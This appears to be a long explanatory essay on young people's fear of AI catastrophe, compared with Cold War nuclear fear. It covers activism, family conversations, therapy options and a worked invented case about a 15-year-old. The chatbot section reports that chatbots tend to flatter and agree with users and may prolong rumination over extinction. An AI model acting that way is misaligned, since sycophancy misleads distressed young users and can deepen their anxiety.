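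To find out whether activism causes hope, researchers could invite a random half of a group of interested teenagers to join a campaign and follow both halves for a year. The GBH trial comes closest to this, but it tested lessons and measured confidence in speaking up rather than hope about the future.

Activism can also take hope away. Millions of Americans joined the nuclear freeze campaign in 1982 because it offered a believable way out. According to Sandman and Valenti, many of them no longer believed in it by 1985, and some had stopped taking part in anything. A teenager whose hope depends on one bill or one march could lose it the same way.

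### What young people can do about AI

In the early 1980s young people could write letters, march and wait until they were old enough to vote. In October 1981 the Children's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, started by teenagers in Vermont, stood in front of the White House and read out letters that children had written to President Reagan. Samantha Smith, a 10-year-old from Maine, wrote to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov and visited his country at his invitation in the summer of 1983.

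Young people have also organised around AI, and some have been more directly involved in lawmaking. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020, when she was 15. At first it campaigned mainly against biased algorithms. In 2024 it co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety measures, but the governor vetoed it. The following year it co-sponsored a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

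The law is a real achievement, but other organisations and a state senator also worked on it, so nobody can say how much credit young people deserve. It also leaves companies free to keep building more powerful systems. Students at MIT, Harvard and other universities have also formed AI safety groups, whose members read research and sometimes go on to do their own. Frightened students in 1983 mostly lacked this form of influence. A physics student could not make a warhead safe for the people it was aimed at, whereas a computer science student might help solve part of the alignment problem. Few teenagers will do so, however, and the rest need something that doesn't depend on being good at mathematics.

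Courses on AI catastrophe can leave this out. In The New Yorker, Galchen described a University of Chicago course called "Are We Doomed?", which covered nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and AI. Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the several dozen students by video in January 2024. When someone asked about safeguards, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six," his own age at the time. He also recommended becoming a plumber. The students laughed, but neither suggestion would help a 20-year-old prevent a catastrophe. Galchen doesn't measure how the course affected them. Anyone evaluating a similar course should ask students about fear and sense of control separately, because the two changed differently in Burnaby, and should ask again some months later.

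### Governments then, companies now

The anti-nuclear movement of the 1980s drew about a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved a nuclear freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. The superpowers never adopted the freeze, though in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to that agreement and how much was due to Gorbachev. Fiske wrote at the time that no one really knew whether citizens' actions would help to prevent a war, so teenagers who felt powerless were not necessarily mistaken.

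The public is in some ways better placed to influence decisions about AI than it was to influence decisions about nuclear weapons. A few companies do most of the leading work, and they need customers, staff and permission to build data centres. Governments are still writing the rules, so a campaign can help shape them, whereas the freeze campaigners opposed military policies that had been in place for decades. Some of the companies' employees are also asking for outside help.

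But citizens can't vote a chief executive out, and a boycott by teenagers would cost the companies little. Opponents of any law that slows American companies can also object that Chinese ones will carry on, much as opponents of the nuclear freeze objected that the Soviet Union would cheat. And if the danger is as close as Jacob Coxon fears, today's 13-year-olds won't be old enough to vote in time, so adults will have to deal with it.

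### Whether to ask children to act

The case for involving young people is that they have to live with the result and many want to take part. In the Burnaby survey taken before the lessons, 83 per cent of the younger pupils said schools should teach quite a bit or a lot about nuclear issues, and most said they had learned little or nothing about them at school.

Opponents have two main objections, one of which is political. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn said that nuclear lessons recruited children to the "propaganda purposes of the teacher" (quoted in Schell). A lesson on AI could likewise recruit children to support a campaign to ban superintelligence, or a company that wants lighter rules. Teachers can reduce this risk by letting pupils argue and choose their own position. Research at Stanford, reported in Education Week, found that students also learned more about nuclear issues when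 teachers encouraged discussion.

The other objection, that preventing a catastrophe is an adult's job, is harder to answer. A 12-year-old who learns that she can help to prevent a war may also conclude that it will be partly her fault if one comes. Some of the children in the 2026 study of drawings and poems already felt this responsibility. A higher score for control can also reflect a false belief. The Burnaby pupils felt better in December than in October, but they had no more power over the superpowers.

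The GBH researchers asked a more modest and honest question, which was whether students felt able to speak up about nuclear policy. A teenager can learn to do that, whatever governments decide. For AI, a school could help older pupils who want to act by showing them how to write to a legislator about a particular bill, and tell them plainly that adults are responsible for what happens to it. Younger children can learn what AI is without being asked to join a campaign.

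## How families and professionals responded

### Talk at home

Cold War teenagers seldom discussed nuclear war with their parents. In California, 51 per cent of the students John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed had never spoken to their parents about it, and another 39 per cent had done so only a few times. These students had learned about it mainly from television, school and newspapers. In Toronto, students talked about nuclear war at home less often than about unemployment or their own job plans. In Sweden, 63 per cent of pupils aged 13 to 15 seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries.

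Beardslee concluded from these surveys that many young people learned of the threat from the media or friends, without help from their usual caregivers, and were "alone with their fears". The surveys are good evidence for how they learned of the threat, but weaker evidence that they were alone with their fears. Teenagers keep many things from their parents, and a student who never mentioned nuclear war at home may have had little to say about it. Some also sought help elsewhere. In Toronto, 16 per cent had sought counselling or advice at school for worries about nuclear war, and 9 per cent had done so outside school. The school figure is twice the share who felt afraid almost every day, so it probably includes students who only asked a teacher a question.

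It is harder to tell whether parents knew how worried their children were. The best test would be to question parents and children separately and compare their answers, but the Finnish and Swedish evidence is less direct. Richter reports that the Finnish researchers who found war at the top of young people's fears wrote that the result "exceeds all the expectations of adults, even mental health workers". Adults had evidently misjudged young people in general, but parents may still have known how their own children felt. When Swedish pupils were asked how worried adults were, only 17 per cent thought they were very worried, and 46 per cent thought they were hardly concerned. If some of those adults were hiding their fear, the pupils had underestimated it.

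### Whether silence or talk made the fear worse

Escalona, Beardslee and Richter thought that adults' silence harmed children. Richter reasoned that children pick up hints anyway, and that what they imagine from them is harder to bear than clear information. Robert Coles and the critics of peace education thought that anxious parents and teachers were passing their own fear on to children who would otherwise have been thinking about other things.

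One result from Toronto counts against Coles. Students who felt afraid every day were no more likely than the others to have parents who had been active on the issue. But only about 80 students felt afraid that often, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

The Californian results are harder to interpret. The most worried students had talked to their parents more often than the others, as one would expect if parents were spreading fear. But these students also scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. Goldenring and Doctor found the same pattern in another 250 students. Perhaps talking made the students more worried without making them unhappy. Perhaps worried students started the conversations, or families who followed the news had children who were both more worried and more confident. Soviet families also seemed to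 discuss nuclear war more than American families did, and their children were both more disturbed by it and more hopeful. However, nearly all of those children had also had official peace lessons.

Neither side had enough evidence to settle the question. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, a 1994 review, found only a few studies of nuclear fear within families.

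Later research on other worries suggests that both sides may have been partly right, because the kind of conversation matters. Psychologists use the term "co-rumination" for when two people repeatedly go over a problem and dwell on how bad it feels. *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026), a psychologist's advice column in ParentMap, cites research on mothers and adolescents that links co-rumination to more anxiety and depression in the children, but also to closer relationships. The column describes a mother who spent an hour with her 12-year-old son looking up facts about ocean warming. She called it one of the best conversations they had ever had, and said it began the worst three months. The link doesn't prove that co-rumination causes anxiety, since an anxious child may also draw a parent into longer and gloomier talks. But co-rumination could plausibly explain how a loving,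 open conversation leaves a child more frightened.

### What clinicians advised in the 1980s

The most common advice was to let children talk and to listen to them. Beardslee wanted this to happen in a lasting relationship with a parent, teacher or doctor who would answer their questions. The surveys found that few young people were having such conversations, which was a reason to offer them, but did not test whether the conversations helped.

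Clinicians also told adults to face their own fear first. This advice is sensible, but it was clinical opinion drawn from practice. Teachers in Brookline, Massachusetts, had found that they needed preparation and support themselves before they could teach the Holocaust, and teachers of lessons on nuclear war reported the same. Beardslee compared the problem to that of therapists who treat cancer patients or Holocaust survivors and have to watch their own reactions.

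Richter recommended giving children the facts along with hope that people could avert the worst, but he thought children would take this seriously only if they saw their parents doing something about the problem. He had concluded from ten years of counselling and research that children respond more to what their parents are than to what they say. In his experience, children could cope with parents who admitted their worries, but parents who hid their misery and expected their child to be cheerful put an unbearable burden on the child. Richter also chaired the West German branch of a doctors' movement against nuclear war, so he had reasons besides therapy for wanting parents to become active. The best support for his view was that Scandinavian pupils with activist parents were often more hopeful, but there are other possible explanations for this.

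Beardslee thought the most important thing to teach young people was that they were not powerless. The action he had in mind was mainly learning about the subject, talking to others and coming to terms with it, rather than political campaigning. Surveys linked a sense of control with hope, and the lessons in Burnaby later raised pupils' sense of control, though not by making them less afraid.

Beardslee admitted that researchers had given almost no attention to what helped young people cope. The advice was therefore mostly reasonable guesses, and parents who apply it to fears about AI today are relying on guesses about nuclear war.

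### Parents and professional bodies in 2026

Molly Kinder was walking home from dropping her children at elementary school in Washington one September morning when she saw AI researchers' posts about extinction. Kinder had worked at the Brookings Institution and founded an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs, but she told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother" (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*).

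*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the same CNN report, describes other mothers. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, thought hard about climate change before having a son three and a half years ago. She had not thought about superintelligent machines, but fear of them is now constantly on her mind. Others look for support in online forums, and one mother from North Carolina went to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development. Kinder proposes a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk.

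These women are frightened for their children, some of whom are too young to have heard of the danger. Their accounts therefore don't show what parents say to a worried teenager, or whether children pick up their parents' fear. But some parents clearly have the problem clinicians worried about in the 1980s, which is that they have to deal with their own fear before they can help with anyone else's.

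Such parents will find little official advice. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Is AI Dangerous for Children?* (2025) warns families about overreliance on chatbots, faked images, privacy and cheating at school, but not about fear of what AI might do to the world. It lists sleep trouble as a possible sign of unhealthy AI use, so the parent of a teenager kept awake by dread of extinction could conclude that the teenager needs less screen time. According to WCW's *Talking to AI*, the American Psychological Association's health advisory on adolescents asks developers to protect young people from manipulation and from losing real relationships. The Kids Mental Health Foundation recommends time limits and a talk about privacy. A psychologist in another ParentMap column begins with Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about existential risk, then sets "doomsday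 scenarios" aside to discuss what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms.

As of December 2026, it appears that no major professional body has yet told families how to respond to a child who fears AI catastrophe. The focus on chatbots is understandable, because millions of children already use them and many parents have yet to discuss even that. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) reports that about 47 per cent of children aged 9 to 12 say no parent or guardian has ever talked to them about AI safety. Professional bodies may also be reluctant to advise on a danger that experts disagree about. But families and professionals can help a frightened child without settling that disagreement, as clinicians tried to do with nuclear war.

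The closest thing to such guidance is about climate change. Therapists quoted in Child Mind Institute's *Kids and Climate Anxiety* say that because this fear is so rational, parents should acknowledge it more plainly than usual. They also suggest that parents show they believe in the child's bravery, because anxious children often fear they can't cope with the anxiety. Both suggestions would suit a fear of AI, but parents would have to supply the facts about AI themselves.

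The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports that adults' concern about emerging technology rose over the past year, and some therapists told reporters that AI now comes up in their daily work. It is unclear how often pupils raise AI catastrophe with school counsellors, or how the counsellors respond.

### Therapies for a fear that may be realistic

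In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a therapist helps someone notice their anxious thoughts, check them against the evidence, and gradually return to things they have avoided out of fear.

Checking against the evidence works better for some thoughts than for others. A therapist can fairly question a teenager's belief that "AI will definitely kill everyone by 2030", because very few experts are that certain. "AI might kill everyone" is not an error of thinking, and a therapist who treats it as one may lose the teenager's trust. But a CBT therapist can leave that thought unchallenged and work on related beliefs and habits, such as believing the uncertainty would be unbearable or checking the news at midnight.

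Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) puts less weight on whether a frightening thought is true, which makes it appealing when nobody can measure the danger. The therapist helps the person notice the thought and accept the fear, then do things that matter to them while still afraid. A teenager who cares about animals might apply for veterinary courses without first deciding how likely human extinction is.

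Many trials support cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders in young people, and a smaller number support acceptance and commitment therapy. It is unclear whether anyone has tested either therapy on young people's fear of nuclear war or AI catastrophe. Therapists who use them for these fears rely on trials with patients who mostly feared other things, such as social situations or being away from their parents.

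A third treatment, Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), works through the parents. They learn to tell the child that the fear is hard and that they are confident the child can handle it, and to do less to help the child avoid anxiety. One trial found SPACE as effective as individual CBT, according to ParentMap. That trial, too, treated ordinary anxiety disorders. For AI doom distress, doing less might mean no longer giving the same reassurance ten times a night. The ParentMap column separately suggests twenty minutes of real talk followed by something physical or practical, such as a walk or a letter to a member of Congress. It cites research linking despair with helplessness, but the time limit is one psychologist's judgement.

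Some reassurances are weaker than they sound. In Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, the psychologist Jerri Lynn Hogg says it is natural for people to fear any new technology. This may help someone who is nervous about using AI. But if a teenager is frightened because the people building AI say it could kill everyone, the teenager could fairly reply that the makers of earlier office computers gave no such warning.

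### Taking distress to a chatbot

In 1983, teenagers who didn't talk to their parents could talk to a friend or keep quiet. Many teenagers now talk to AI. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey that asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, from a nationally representative panel, whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

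| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% of all respondents |
| Did so at least monthly | 42.8% of those users |
| Found the advice somewhat helpful | 66.7% of those users |
| Found it very helpful | 25.0% of those users |
| Had told nobody about it | 63.3% of those users |
| Had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor | 16.4% of those users |

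The 19.2 per cent represents about eight million people, but many of them are adults. Among those aged 12 to 14, 23 of 229 had done it, or one in ten, compared with about one in five of those aged 15 to 17 and one in four of those aged 18 to 21. (These shares by age are not weighted to match the population.)

Use is probably growing, though it is hard to say how fast. An earlier survey by the same team found 13.1 per cent. McBain and colleagues date that survey to 2024, but the methods section of the paper that reported it, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives February and March 2025, which would put the two surveys only about nine months apart. The earlier question also left out "stressed", a word that describes many teenagers, so adding it could account for some of the increase.

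Young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice, so chatbots are not simply replacing professional help. High ratings do not show that the advice was good, because chatbots tend to flatter people and agree with them, as McBain and colleagues point out.

The survey didn't cover what the young people were upset about, so it can't show how many took a fear of AI catastrophe to an AI. For those who do, the chatbot's agreement could be a particular problem. A friend gets tired of the subject or falls asleep, but a chatbot will keep discussing extinction for as long as the teenager keeps typing, which could become a form of co-rumination. It may also offer a figure of about 10 per cent, as many models did when Kauk put the survey question to them, and the teenager may mistake this for the result of a calculation.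 A good answer could equally calm the teenager down and suggest telling a parent. Researchers could test these possibilities.

*Talking to children about AI*, from the British children's charity NSPCC, advises parents to encourage children to take worries and feelings to a trusted adult, not to AI. That is a reasonable rule for a 9-year-old, but a 16-year-old who already confides in a chatbot may stop mentioning it. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Jonathan Cantor, one of the survey's researchers, says adults should start conversations about how young people use chatbots and what role chatbots should play. An adult who asks with curiosity is more likely to learn what the chatbot said.

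### An invented case

Callum is an invented 15-year-old. In September 2026 he reads a claim on his phone that AI will kill everyone by 2030. By late November he lies awake until 2 a.m. most nights, and when his mother mentions a university open day, he says there is no point.

His mother should first find out what he means, perhaps by asking what he read and what he thinks will happen. He might expect to die or to live in a world where no employer wants him, and these fears need different answers. She should ask how often he feels afraid, what he does when he can't sleep, and what else he has given up. She should also ask whether he thinks anyone can still prevent what he fears, because among high school seniors during the Cold War, hopelessness was linked to poor mental health much more strongly than frequent worry was. If he has talked to a chatbot about his fears, she can ask to read the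 conversation with him.

She should also ask directly whether he has thought about hurting or killing himself. Research has not found that asking puts the idea into a child's head, though many parents fear it will.

Callum has run together Jacob Coxon's date and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, so when she turns to the facts, she can start by separating them. Even Hubinger, one of the people who frightened him, may well think Callum is much more likely than not to be alive in 2036. She can add that experts disagree enormously and that nobody has been able to measure the risk. She should not promise that a catastrophe won't happen.

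Axios notes that influential figures in AI have for years held views similar to those in Hubinger's post, though many people read the post as marketing because it came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If she told Callum that the warnings were just marketing, he could look this up in a minute and would then have less reason to believe the other things she tells him.

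She can make a case for preparing for university that doesn't depend on the danger being small. Callum would start in 2029 and graduate in about 2032. If the chance of catastrophe in the next decade is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will reach his twenties and have to live with whatever he decided at 15. Keeping up with school takes some evenings, a much smaller loss than he could suffer by giving up. The argument gets weaker the higher he thinks the risk is, and he may reply that he would rather enjoy the time he has. She can agree that he should enjoy it, and that he doesn't have to choose a course this month. If his real worry is that AI will do every job he might train for, she needs to talk about work instead.

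She could then say something like, "It's hard not to know, and I think you can cope with not knowing," and suggest a walk or a meal. If he asks whether she is scared and she is, she can say so, as Richter would have advised, without describing her fears in detail. They can agree to keep his phone out of his room at night, and she can ask his teachers whether they have noticed a change.

If Callum still sees his friends, laughs at things and sleeps better within a week or two, his parents can probably manage this at home. Two months of broken sleep is already a good reason to see a doctor, who can look for depression as well as anxiety. Atlanta Parent's *From Worry to Wellness* suggests considering help when anxiety comes several days a week, is at least moderately intense, and the child can't recover from it. For Callum, these signs would make an assessment more urgent:

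- he avoids school, friends or activities he used to like
- he has felt low or lost interest in almost everything for two weeks or more
- he is eating much less, or using alcohol or drugs to sleep
- he feels hopeless about everything, including things that have nothing to do with AI

If he talks about suicide or has hurt himself, his mother should stay with him and get help the same day, from a doctor, a crisis line or an emergency department.

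None of these signs depends on how dangerous AI is, so the doctor doesn't need an opinion on superintelligence. It would still help if Callum's mother explained what he had read and who wrote it. Otherwise, a doctor who missed the news in September might mistake Callum's belief that AI could kill everyone for a symptom, when he got it from AI researchers.
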